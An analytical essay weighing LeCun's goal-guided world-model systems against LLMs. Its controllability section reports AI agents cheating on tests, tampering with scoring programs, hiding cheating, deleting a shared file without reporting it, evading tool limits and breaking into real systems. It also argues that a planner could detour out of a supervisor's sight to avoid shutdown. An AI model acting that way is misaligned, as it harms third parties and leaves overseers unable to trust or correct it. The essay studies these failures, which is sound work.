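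Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols, probably because an encoder turns the image into numbers before the reasoning begins. If those numbers don't record which mugs are steaming, the model can't recover that information by reasoning further. A model that could zoom in and look again might do better, but Kelly and colleagues deliberately excluded tools.

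The exam overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because its designers kept only questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Only 16 of its 544 questions concern gravity, hidden objects and similar matters, so neither a high nor a low score would show whether a model understands how things move. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has the same limitation. Its 2,876 questions cover 21 skills such as counting, tracing lines and recognising mirror images, which makes it useful for finding out exactly what a model fails to see.

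The gap between people and models has nearly closed on written questions about space and movement. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, nine people averaged 83.7% and a version of Claude Fable scored 81.9%. Its makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model.

The best evidence for LeCun's position is a test of intuitive physics by Garrido and colleagues (2025), which he cites in the Brown slides. The test used pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, for instance because an object vanished behind a screen. A V-JEPA model's prediction error was reliably higher for the impossible video. A model that predicted pixels did little better than chance, and so did multimodal LLMs. Those LLMs dated from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison with pixel prediction is less dated because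 it concerns the training method.

Interactive puzzles test whether a model can learn how its actions change a situation. LLMs failed at the number game in Alaswad and colleagues' experiment, which involved no images, so perception can't be the only problem, though those models were old too.

### Tokens, data or the training objective?

The remaining gap has three plausible explanations: tokens are the wrong format for physical data, robots have too little training data, or the models learn to predict the wrong thing.

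The token format matters most for raw sensor data. According to LeCun's slides, an Airbus A380 has 25,000 sensors, each measured 5,000 times a second. If every reading became one token, a single aircraft would produce 30 trillion tokens, the size of an LLM training set, in less than three days. The data would need to be compressed before it could sensibly be fed to a language model. For cameras, however, the problem is smaller than LeCun suggests. Vision-language models generally take in images as continuous values rather than entries from a fixed vocabulary, and they still make errors such as miscounting mugs. His point that nobody can list all possible images is an objection to generating images as tokens, not to taking them as input.

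Scarce data better explains robots' difficulties. One of the largest robot datasets, which Xiaomi used for a model cited in *ActionCodec2* (2026), has more than 100,000 hours of real movements. At the reading speed LeCun assumes, the text used to train an LLM would take about 1.3 billion hours to read, or 13,000 times as long. Variety also seems to matter. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of π0.7's robot data, its performance on new tasks fell substantially, and much more than when they removed a random 20%. RoboJEPA, which uses the kind of prediction LeCun prefers, also came close to the limit of its data, so changing the training objective didn't solve the shortage.

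Alaswad and colleagues blame the training objective, arguing that nothing in next-token training forces a model's internal picture of the world to be causally correct. For example, cars with their wipers on tend to drive more slowly because it is raining. A model that only predicts what it observes could infer that switching on the wipers slows the car. A world model takes the action as a separate input, so it can in principle learn what the wipers do. But Alaswad and colleagues concede that a world model trained only on passive recordings can make the same mistake. Correcting it requires data in which someone tries the wipers on a dry day.

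On present evidence, a shortage of varied robot data probably explains most of the gap in robotics, and weak visual encoders explain much of the gap in perception tests. The training objective may well explain why children need so much less practice, but Garrido and colleagues' result is about judging videos, not acting. The use of tokens seems to matter least, except for industrial sensors, the market LeCun has described for AMI Labs.

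One large experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would train 18 models of the same size with the same amount of computation, covering every combination of:

- **format:** tokens or continuous values
- **objective:** copying the recorded action, predicting the next image, or predicting the next latent state
- **robot data:** 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 hours

They would then freeze each model, attach the same small action network to it, and give it 20 hours of practice on tasks that were not in any of the recordings.

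| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Continuous versions do better with every objective and every amount of data |
| Scarce data | All versions improve with more data, and the differences between them shrink |
| Training objective | Models that predict latent states learn the new tasks with much less practice, even when all models have 100,000 hours of data |

The shared action network does not plan, so the experiment would test what the models had learned, not how they search. A clear win for latent prediction would still be the strongest support yet for LeCun's explanation of why a teenager learns to drive so quickly. If the differences between the models disappeared at 100,000 hours, companies that build robots on language models would have little reason to switch.

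## Is a system with an explicit goal easier to control?

Companies might prefer goal-guided systems to LLMs if they were easier to control, even if they were no more capable. In the Harvard slides, LeCun promised systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk that Language Log transcribed, he said that developers make LLMs safe by fine-tuning them.

Fine-tuning changes an LLM's parameters to make it less likely to do certain things, so a safety rule taught this way is only a tendency. In LeCun's planner, the rule is a separate term in the calculation, and the planner applies it to every plan it considers, whatever the user has asked for.

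Engineers could test the guardrail on its own and tighten it by raising a number instead of retraining the model. The system might also be harder to persuade to break a rule. An LLM takes in its developer's rules, its user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, so a sentence planted on the page can affect whether the model follows the rules. In LeCun's design, the request sets the task cost, and its wording can't lower the guardrail cost unless the configurator changes the cost weights.

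But the contrast is less sharp than LeCun suggests. Developers also surround their LLMs with separate safeguards that they can switch off for testing. LeCun, who called LLMs "not controllable" in 2024, said in Seoul in October 2026 that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

### Accepting a goal, pursuing it and having the right one

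"Control" can mean that a system accepts a goal from its user, that it pursues the goal reliably, or that the goal includes everything people want, even what they didn't think to mention. A robot that clears a hallway by throwing the coats and shoes into a skip is controlled in the first two senses but not the third, because its goal left out the owner's wish to keep them.

LLMs are much easier to give goals to than the JEPA planners tested so far. A user can describe almost any goal to an LLM in a sentence, while those planners need a picture of the finished result.

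LeCun's claim is mostly that a planner will reliably pursue the goal it is given. A planner chooses whatever has the lowest total cost, so its designers know what it minimises, which they don't know for an LLM. But whether the cost function matches what people want depends on whoever wrote or trained it.

### How reliably do LLMs follow directions?

The security start-up Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

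The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported in early December.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
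| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst of these LLMs cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, which suggests that an LLM's reliability depends heavily on how its developer trains it. LeCun could fairly answer that even the lowest rate, 0.8%, is not zero. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 agent tasks a day would have 80 cases of cheating daily, although everyday work probably offers fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios.

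Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Some found published solutions online, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. The harshest instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under these instructions, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. Four models cheated more after a warning. Cheating after a warning also involved less searching of the web and more probing of the testing system.

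Models that cheat may not admit it afterwards, either. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Some of this behaviour also occurs outside artificial tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took when it shouldn't have:

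- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In the last two cases, Claude got around an obstacle that someone had put there on purpose. An agent that gave up at every obstacle would be useless, so developers have to teach a model which ones it may work around. Training that rewards only the final result doesn't teach this.

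OpenAI tries to state the difference in words in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The revised version treats a user's instructions as usually the clearest sign of that intent. A principle this broad covers the deleted cache file, which a list of specific rules could easily miss. But the document affects a model's behaviour only through training or the prompt, and nobody can look up how much weight the trained model gives to each value.

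### "Exactly what they've been asked to do"

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Asked about this and similar incidents in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun replied that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

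The evidence partly supports him. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a Claude model that couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. Axios concluded that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had stayed focused on their tests and had not pursued goals of their own. The Claude model stopped attacking one cloud account after identifying it as unrelated to the exercise.

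Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such break-ins. In each, Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found these four cases among 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Leaky sandboxes don't explain everything, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The researchers who studied the four break-ins also edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway.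 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepts LeCun's point about poor security but also blames the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

LeCun's reply works against his own argument, because if those agents did exactly what people asked and still broke into other companies' computers, then doing what people ask isn't enough for safety. He has said that his own systems can do nothing except accomplish the goals they receive. Such a planner, with the goal "obtain the protected file" and no guardrails, would scan 9,000 machines if its world model predicted that scanning them would help.

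LeCun would presumably say that this is why his design has guardrails. A guardrail might add a penalty equal to the probability of harming a real system multiplied by a weight w. But in the four break-ins, a planner that believed what Claude was told in the evaluation would have put that probability at zero, so the penalty would have been zero for any w and would not have stopped it.

The edited transcript supports LeCun's view better. If the planner assigned a 10% probability to the target being real, w = 20 would add 2 to the cost of attacking, and w = 100 would add 10. Its designers could calculate in advance how high that probability would have to be to make it stop. Nobody could calculate that for Mythos 5, which identified the danger but did not act on it.

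### Who writes the guardrail?

Collisions are fairly easy to penalise because a program can measure the distance between a robot and a person. Writing a formula for the deleted cache file is much harder. A penalty for deleting anything would stop the agent from doing its job, while a penalty for deleting files that other people need requires a way to find out which files they need. For fraud or manipulation, there may be no usable formula.

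Alternatively, engineers could train a network on people's judgements and use its score as the cost. This network would be much like the reward model that developers use to fine-tune LLMs, and it can make the same mistakes. In these cases, safety by design also depends on training. LeCun's system would use the trained network before every action, whereas developers usually use an LLM's reward model during training. That could still be useful, because engineers could replace a faulty cost without changing the rest of the system.

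A guardrail also covers only what the world model represents. In the factory yard, the short route has a task cost of 1 and the long route has a task cost of 3. With the true collision risk of 0.2 on the short route, the guardrail needs a weight of 10 to make the robot take the long one. If the model predicts a risk of 0.02 instead, the weight needed rises to 100. If the encoder leaves out forklifts, the predicted risk is 0 and no weight is enough.

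With a hard limit, no one would have to choose a weight. The planner could reject every plan with a predicted risk above 0.05, however much time it would save. This would block the dangerous route if the world model predicts a risk of 0.2 for it, but not if the model predicts 0.02.

### Searching for mistakes

A world model that is usually right can still lead to a bad plan, because the planner looks for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which may be one whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose there are many slightly different ways to drive through the forklift lane, all with a true risk of 0.2. The world model gets the risk right for 99% of them and puts it at 0.02 for the rest. At w = 20, the predicted cost is 5 for the correctly judged plans, 1.4 for the misjudged ones, and 3 for the long route. The planner will therefore use the forklift lane if it finds even one misjudged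 plan.

If it tests one plan for the lane, the chance of a mistake is 1%. If it tests 100, the chance of at least one mistake is 63%, and if it tests 1,000, a mistake is almost certain. These figures assume that the errors are independent. In practice, similar plans probably share many errors, so the chance would rise more slowly, but it would still rise with the number of plans tested. RoboJEPA's planner tested 4,096 sequences in each round. In the block-pushing experiment, gradient descent found plans with a much lower predicted cost but succeeded less often, which may be a harmless example of this problem.

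In his Harvard slides, LeCun suggests a partial remedy: planning for the worst case instead of the average. Suppose the world model predicts five possible futures for the short route, and a forklift hits the robot in one of them. The average risk is 0.2, but the worst-case risk is 1, so the robot goes around whenever w exceeds 2.

This protects the robot against dangers that the world model predicts are possible, but not against those it leaves out. It can also make the robot choose the more dangerous route. If the model generates 1,000 futures for the long route and a pedestrian steps in front of the robot in one of them, that route's worst-case risk is also 1. The totals are then 1 + w for the forklift lane and 3 + w for the long route, so the robot takes the forklift lane at every weight. A sensible designer would ignore sufficiently unlikely futures, but would then need to choose a threshold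 and trust the model's probabilities.

### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody knows what to put in the cost module described in LeCun's 2022 paper to make a highly capable system care about people or stay under their control. LeCun suggests that a robot's built-in costs might include equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes objects that each of these gives a capable planner a reason to resist control. For example, a robot that avoids running out of power benefits from making sure nobody can stop it from recharging.

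Ordinary tasks can have the same effect. Suppose a robot's objective assigns a penalty of 10 for failing to deliver a parcel, and the robot predicts a 30% chance that a supervisor will switch it off on the way. The expected penalty is 3. If a detour out of the supervisor's sight removes that risk and adds a penalty of only 1 for delay, the detour is the better plan. This requires a world model that can predict the supervisor's behaviour and a plan long enough to include the detour's benefit, but no desire to survive. A robot that plans ten seconds ahead has little opportunity for such behaviour, but LeCun hopes to build systems that plan much further ahead.

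LeCun also suggested costs that would make a system friendly, for example by making people's company and praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes considers one way to build this. People could rate video clips for how happy the humans in them look, and engineers could train a network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it, and put it in the cost module. A system that minimised this cost might keep people drugged, since they would look happy and praise it. It might also find odd visual patterns that get a very high happiness score with no happy person present.

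LeCun requires that the built-in costs never change. Freezing the network that computes them stops the system from rewriting its score, but also preserves any mistakes in the network. Byrnes adds that the trainable critic must estimate future costs for plans unlike any it was trained on, so the planner can exploit the critic's errors too.

His examples are speculative and apply to far more capable systems than today's planners. He also accepts that a solution probably exists, because human brains somehow produce kindness. But his central objection holds up well, because the 2022 paper relies on the cost module to make the system safe and says very little about how to build one that would.

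*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* accepts that LeCun's 2022 design (H-JEPA) would need modifying, and suggests changes that might deal with Byrnes's objections. It also recommends that even people who don't expect the design to work study it, as practice for finding faults in safety proposals that AI systems write.

LeCun gave a more general answer to worries about control in Seoul, where he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, and that AI will improve gradually. If progress is gradual, engineers should have time to find bad cost functions in weak systems before they build strong ones.

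### Has anyone tested the guardrails?

Aircraft became safe through extensive testing, and the guardrails in LeCun's design have not been tested comparably. In the Brown slides, LeCun writes that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints", but the planning experiments he cites there don't test guardrails. Neither do the later experiments with RoboJEPA and with the hierarchical planner that Zhang, Terver and colleagues built. The general idea is not new, since researchers in safe reinforcement learning train agents with a separate cost for unsafe states, sometimes using learned world models. But even if guardrails worked against a known hazard in a familiar simulation, they might still fail when the hazard is rare or the planner searches much more extensively.

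A useful experiment would count actual violations as well as predicted ones. Researchers could have a robot arm avoid a fragile object that rarely appears in its training data, then increase the number of plans the system evaluates. If actual collisions stayed rare, that would be good evidence for LeCun's claim. If predicted risk fell while actual collisions rose, the planner would be choosing plans whose risk its world model underestimates. Giving the same task to an LLM-based robot with a written warning would show whether the explicit guardrail worked any better.

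### A system with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, wants to remove the goal instead of making it explicit. His organisation, LawZero, is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world without acting in it. Fortune (2026) quotes him as "very confident" that it is possible to build AI without hidden goals or agendas.

In LeCun's design, this would mean keeping something like the world model and leaving out the actor and the cost module. A manager could ask how likely a robot on the short route is to hit a forklift, and the system would give a probability. It would not have the goal of delivering a parcel, so it would have no reason to avoid the supervisor.

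The predictive system would still have to be honest, and training could undermine that. If people rewarded it for answers they liked, it might learn to give those answers instead of accurate predictions. It could also easily become part of an agent. Someone could write a short program that used it to evaluate thousands of possible actions and carried out the one most likely to achieve a goal. Together, the program and the system would be a planner much like LeCun's. Companies that want software to do work for them would have a strong incentive to write that program.

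Bengio's proposal might be most useful for improving guardrails. A predictor with no goal involving the parcel could supply the collision risk that the yard planner needs, and engineers could train and test it separately. But the predictor would still make some mistakes, and a planner that could submit thousands of plans would tend to find ones that it wrongly approved. The designers would therefore have to limit how many plans the planner could submit and make the predictor more accurate.

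## If the two designs merge, have language models been replaced?

A program can turn a predictor into a planner by using it to search for actions, so the AI systems of 2030 may well combine language models with goal-guided systems. Researchers are already building such combinations. Whether they would count as replacing LLMs depends on the definition of replacement, and each side could choose a definition that supports its view.

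### An LLM as a very limited world model

In the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) argues that LLMs and world models were never opposites. In Dubois's account, an LLM's state is the text so far, its only action is adding a token, and the next state is the text with that token at the end. If the state is "The capital of Norway is" and the action is adding "Oslo", the next state is "The capital of Norway is Oslo".

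In this sense every LLM is a world model, but the argument proves less than it seems to because the rule is trivial. Adding a word to a sentence doesn't require a neural network. An LLM uses everything it has learned to choose the token, which is the actor's role in LeCun's design. Dubois accepts that an LLM mixes the roles of simulator and agent.

Dubois's better evidence comes from a transformer that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then read the state of the board from its internal activity with more than 99% accuracy. Dubois concludes that tokens are only the interface, and that LeCun overlooks the representation behind them when he criticizes token prediction. This is a good reply to the claim that token prediction cannot produce a model of the world, but it doesn't show that the network compares possible moves before choosing one.

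*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) argues that next-token prediction has the mathematical form of a JEPA whose two views are the beginning of a text and its continuation. The sum that normalises the token probabilities prevents collapse, as SIGReg does in LeJEPA.

### Four steps from tokens to latent states

Dubois places several training methods between next-token prediction and JEPA. A small puzzle shows why researchers want them. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model is given a list of all the links and has to write the path to a given end point. Only the first step is hard, because it requires looking ahead. During ordinary training, the model sees the correct earlier steps, so it can look up each later step in the list and never learn to plan. With two paths, a model that had learned only to look up links would choose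 the right path half the time.

Extra output layers let a model **predict several tokens at once** rather than only the next one. Dubois calls this a near-free upgrade and cites a 15% gain on short programming problems. Other results are mixed. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 8-billion-parameter models that had 16 attempts at each problem. Training them to predict an extra token raised the share of programming problems they solved from 47.8% to 54.1% on one test, but lowered the share of competition mathematics problems from 34.2% to 30.9%. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method helped smaller models with an arithmetic planning puzzle but made them worse at general language tasks.

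Mahajan and colleagues trained a second language model to read text backwards, then taught the main model to predict the second one's internal summary of the upcoming text. Accuracy on a set of easier science questions rose from 71.8% to 76.6%, while accuracy on competition mathematics barely changed. The second model was as large as the first, so the method roughly doubled the computation needed for training. The extra computation may be worthwhile if developers run short of text. When the researchers limited training to 50 billion distinct tokens, repeated 20 times, every method that trained the model to predict further ahead did better than next-token prediction.

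**The next latent state.** In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a small network that predicts the transformer's next latent state from its current one and the next token:

ĥₜ₊₁ = Pred(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

This is the planner's world model with a token in place of an action. It solved the path puzzle almost every time, even with seven paths. On ordinary language benchmarks, the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters rose only from 58.82% to 59.21%. The small network can also draft tokens for the main model to check, which made generating text up to 3.3 times faster. Dubois expects transformers to be less suited to predicting a list of continuous values, but Teoh and colleagues left the transformer unchanged.

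JEPA, the last step in Dubois's series, predicts the latent state of a future observation after an action in the world. Instead of text, developers need records of what a system observed, what it did and what followed. Dubois estimates that about a billion such samples exist, compared with 10 trillion tokens of text. He probably overstates the drop in available data, since V-JEPA 2 needed little robot data after learning from ordinary video, but RoboJEPA did run short of recordings.

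The table shows the resources each step requires. The training speeds come from Teoh and colleagues, who ran all the methods on the same processor.

| What the network predicts | Training data | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | Ordinary text | None |
| Several tokens | Ordinary text | Training is 9% slower with one extra token and 45% slower with eight |
| Summary of the future | Ordinary text | About twice the computation, for the learned version |
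| Next latent state | Ordinary text | No slowdown one step ahead, 44% slower with eight steps |
| Latent state after an action | Observations paired with actions | New data, and possibly a new kind of network |

All these methods concern what a network learns to predict, and none adds a search for actions that achieve a goal. The model that Teoh and colleagues trained still writes one token at a time and doesn't need the extra network to do so. A developer could therefore follow most of Dubois's path and still sell the kind of LLM that LeCun criticises.

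### Language models trained with a JEPA loss

LeCun has worked on one of these mixtures himself. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, keep next-token training and add a second loss that makes the model's latent states follow a nearly straight path through a text. The training program picks three positions, s, r and t, in order, and computes

1 − cos(hₜ − hᵣ, hᵣ − hₛ)

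If the latent state moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 0), the two movements have the same direction and the loss is 0. If it goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) instead, the two movements are at right angles and the loss is 1.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to turn English descriptions into search patterns. With the extra loss, the model needed a sixteenth of the examples to match the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on the full set. This is a large reduction, but on one narrow task. An earlier method, LLM-JEPA, also improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) points out that it needs naturally paired data, such as a program and its description. The new loss works on any text and applies only in training, so the finished model runs like any other LLM. If the method works at scale, LeCun will have helped keep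 LLMs in use for longer.

Removing token prediction altogether is much harder. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) trained similar JEPAs on images and on text, and the text version collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the same averaging that makes video predictions blur. There is usually one likely way to fill in a missing patch of an image, but a missing phrase may have many good completions with quite different meanings. The experiment used only 100,000 sentences, and Dinh and Vo don't rule out other forms of latent prediction for language. So far, the JEPA methods that work for LLMs keep a token-prediction loss.

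### Diffusion models that revise a whole passage

Diffusion language models change how the text is produced. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest type, which starts with a passage of only blanks, predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps a few of them and repeats the process. This type never changes a token it has kept. Newer models either blank out some tokens again or start from random words and let the network replace any of them at any step.

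Google's DiffusionGemma starts from random words. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it refines blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 passes on average and writes roughly 1,500 tokens a second on one processor. When an ordinary LLM serves a single user, the processor spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory. DiffusionGemma is faster because a diffusion model does more work with each fetch.

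The drawback is that DiffusionGemma performs somewhat worse than Gemma 4, the ordinary LLM from which Google made it. Tokens chosen in the same pass can also clash, producing phrases like "she sell". Kuleshov and colleagues cite estimates that training a diffusion model from scratch takes 16 times as much computation as training an ordinary LLM to the same accuracy, although later work has reduced the gap. Google avoided most of this extra computation by converting a finished model, which took less than 10% of the original number of training tokens. DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time.

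For LeCun's forecast, the most interesting feature of diffusion models is that a user can steer them while they write. A second network, the classifier, estimates how likely the unfinished text is to have some desired property, and the system combines the two:

log P(guided) = log P(model) + γ × log P(property) + constant

Suppose the language model gives one revision a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, while the classifier gives the first a 0.1 chance of having the property and the second a 0.9 chance. Without guidance, the system would choose the first revision 80% of the time. With guidance, it would choose the second 69% of the time at γ = 1 and 95% of the time at γ = 2.

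Reversing the signs turns each logarithm into an energy and the formula into a weighted sum of costs like the yard planner's. The user supplies the desired property as a goal when running the model, and γ is a weight that anyone can read. Setting γ too high causes trouble here too. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of drug design, where strong guidance can produce molecules that nobody could make. A steered diffusion model therefore has an explicit goal, but the goal concerns the text itself, and the system doesn't predict what will happen when someone acts on that text.

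Ordinary LLMs can also learn to revise. In *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, Gat, Shaul and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to revisit its most recent tokens and replace some of them based on what followed. Its results on reasoning and programming tests improved by a relative 5% to 10%.

### Energy-based reasoners and planners that talk

Energy-based reasoning models score a candidate answer as a whole and then improve it. Logical Intelligence, a start-up that LeCun advises, announced one called Kona in January 2026 and demonstrated it on Sudoku. Sudoku suits the method because a program can count the broken rules in a full grid and change any square to reduce them. Saying what the score should measure in a business plan is much harder, and one puzzle is weak evidence for a product. Energy-based transformers, which Alexi Gladstone and colleagues introduced in 2025,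 are closer to LLMs. They improve a guess at the next token by gradient descent before moving to the following one, so they search at every step but still write in order.

Other systems use an LLM to translate a request or a set of rules, and leave the decisions to a conventional planning program or, in the number game that Alaswad and colleagues invented, to a trained agent. The language part could shrink further. *VL-JEPA* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about images by predicting the meaning of the answer in latent space, and *ER-JEPA* (2026) notes that it uses a text decoder only when someone needs words. No public system yet combines a learned world model, a planner and an LLM into an assistant that competes with the leading LLMs on general work.

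### What the laboratories disclose

Developers of open models publish their designs. Gemma 4, for example, is a transformer with 25.2 billion parameters and uses about 3.8 billion of them for each token. Mahajan and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-3, MiMo and Nemotron-3 as large models that already use multi-token prediction, so Dubois's first step is common practice.

Much less is known about the strongest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google present GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 as successors to their earlier language models, but have not published the new models' sizes, full network designs or training losses. One of these companies could already have added a JEPA loss without any customer noticing, because the developer can discard the network that computed the loss after training. A useful test of replacement therefore can't depend on how a company trained its model.

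### Three tests of replacement

LLMs will have been replaced when they are no longer the central component of the most capable and most used AI systems. Three tests make this definition easier to apply:

1. **What are the top-ranked systems built on?** Take the five highest-ranked systems on an independent ranking that covers many kinds of work. For each, find out what happens when someone swaps one part for a version two years older. The part whose replacement does the most damage is the one the system is built on. Outsiders can often see this, because many agent programs let users choose the model.
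2. **What does most paid use run on?** Add up what customers spend on AI models and see whether more than half goes to LLMs. Company accounts give a rough answer. A mixed product counts under whichever part costs most to run.
3. **Which component makes the decisions?** Look for cases in which the LLM recommends one action and the planner gives another the lowest cost. The component that makes the decisions is the one whose choice the system carries out.

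In December 2026, the answer to all three questions is LLMs. They dominate the rankings and sales, and LLM agents generally choose their own actions.

The table applies the tests to four kinds of system, supposing that each in turn became both the most capable and the most used.

| System | Built on | Main cost | Decides | LLMs replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with a proof checker | LLM | LLM | LLM, though the checker can reject its work | No |
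| LLM that calls a world model | LLM | Usually the LLM | LLM | No |
| World model that calls an LLM | Planner and world model | Depends on how much text it writes | Planner | Yes, if the planner also costs more to run |
| Diffusion language model | Language model | Language model | Language model, with a classifier if someone adds one | No, but the autoregressive kind has been |

The proof checker is the easiest case to judge. The work on the Riemann hypothesis could have used another reliable checker instead of Lean, but it would have ended if a much older model had replaced Claude. An LLM chose what to try, though LeCun could correctly say that proposing steps and testing them against a fixed standard is a form of search.

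The second and third cases can contain identical parts but differ in which part selects the action. In the second, the LLM selects it, and may ignore the world model's prediction after querying it. In the third, the planner selects it, because the program always carries out the plan with the lowest predicted cost. A company could turn one system into the other by changing a few lines of code, and its customers might not notice. Even in the third case, the LLM may have written the cost function from the customer's request, which gives it a good deal of influence over what the planner does.

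The usual definition of an LLM includes some diffusion models and excludes others that people would use in the same way. DiffusionGemma qualifies because it began as a network that predicted the next token. LLaDA, an open diffusion model, strictly speaking does not, because it learned from the start by filling in blanks. It makes more sense to count both as language models. If diffusion models took over, LeCun's 2024 statement that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" would have come true, but not his forecast that goal-guided systems would replace them.

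### One future, two winners

Suppose that in 2030 the leading AI product manages purchasing for large companies, and that systems like it handle most other office work. An LLM turns a manager's typed request into a cost function, writes to suppliers and drafts contracts. A learned world model predicts prices, delays and stock levels, and a planner uses these predictions to decide which orders to place. The LLM accounts for 80% of the running cost. Replacing either the LLM or the world model with a version two years older cuts the success rate from 90% to 60%.

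The first test is a tie, the second favours the LLM, and the third favours the planner. Someone who had backed LLMs could say that every customer talks to one and that most of the spending goes on one. Someone who had backed LeCun could say that the system searches for actions that achieve an explicit goal, and that the LLM now has only a supporting role. Both descriptions would be accurate. LeCun's prediction that nobody would still be using LLMs would be false, but his more careful prediction, that they would stop being the central component, would be arguable.

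The tests show where the disagreement lies in a case like this, though they don't remove the ambiguity. The first two measure whether LLMs have lost their position, and LLMs should fail both before anyone declares them replaced. The third helps to identify the successor. By that standard the purchasing system has not replaced LLMs, though LeCun would have been right about something important. If the planner's share of the running cost later rose above half and its world model became the harder part to do without, the verdict would change, even if the manager's screen looked the same.

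## How likely is replacement, and which observations would change the estimate?

LLMs are still the central component of AI, and LeCun's latest prediction is that this will change by mid-2031. Each side tends to interpret the technical evidence according to its own theory. New designs have displaced old ones several times before, and that history is a more neutral place to start.

### How quickly did earlier designs take over?

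Until about 2014, the best translation programs were phrase-based, meaning they stored translations of short phrases and searched for the highest-scoring combination. Recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep updating an internal summary, then replaced them. Transformers replaced recurrent networks, first in translation and then in almost all language tasks. In vision, transformers overtook convolutional networks, which check every part of an image for small patterns.

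| Old design | New design | First papers | In the lead by | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based translation | Recurrent networks | 2014 | 2016 | Five networks together scored 34.8 on an English–French test, against 33.3 |
| Recurrent networks | Transformers | 2017 | 2018 | Scored 28.4 on an English–German test, over 2 points above the previous best, after much less training |
| Convolutional networks | Transformers | 2020 | About 2022 | Beat the best convolutional networks after training on 300 million images, but not after training on 1.3 million |

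The translation scores use BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches human ones. The first pair comes from the lecture slides *Attention & Transformers*, and the English–German result comes from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

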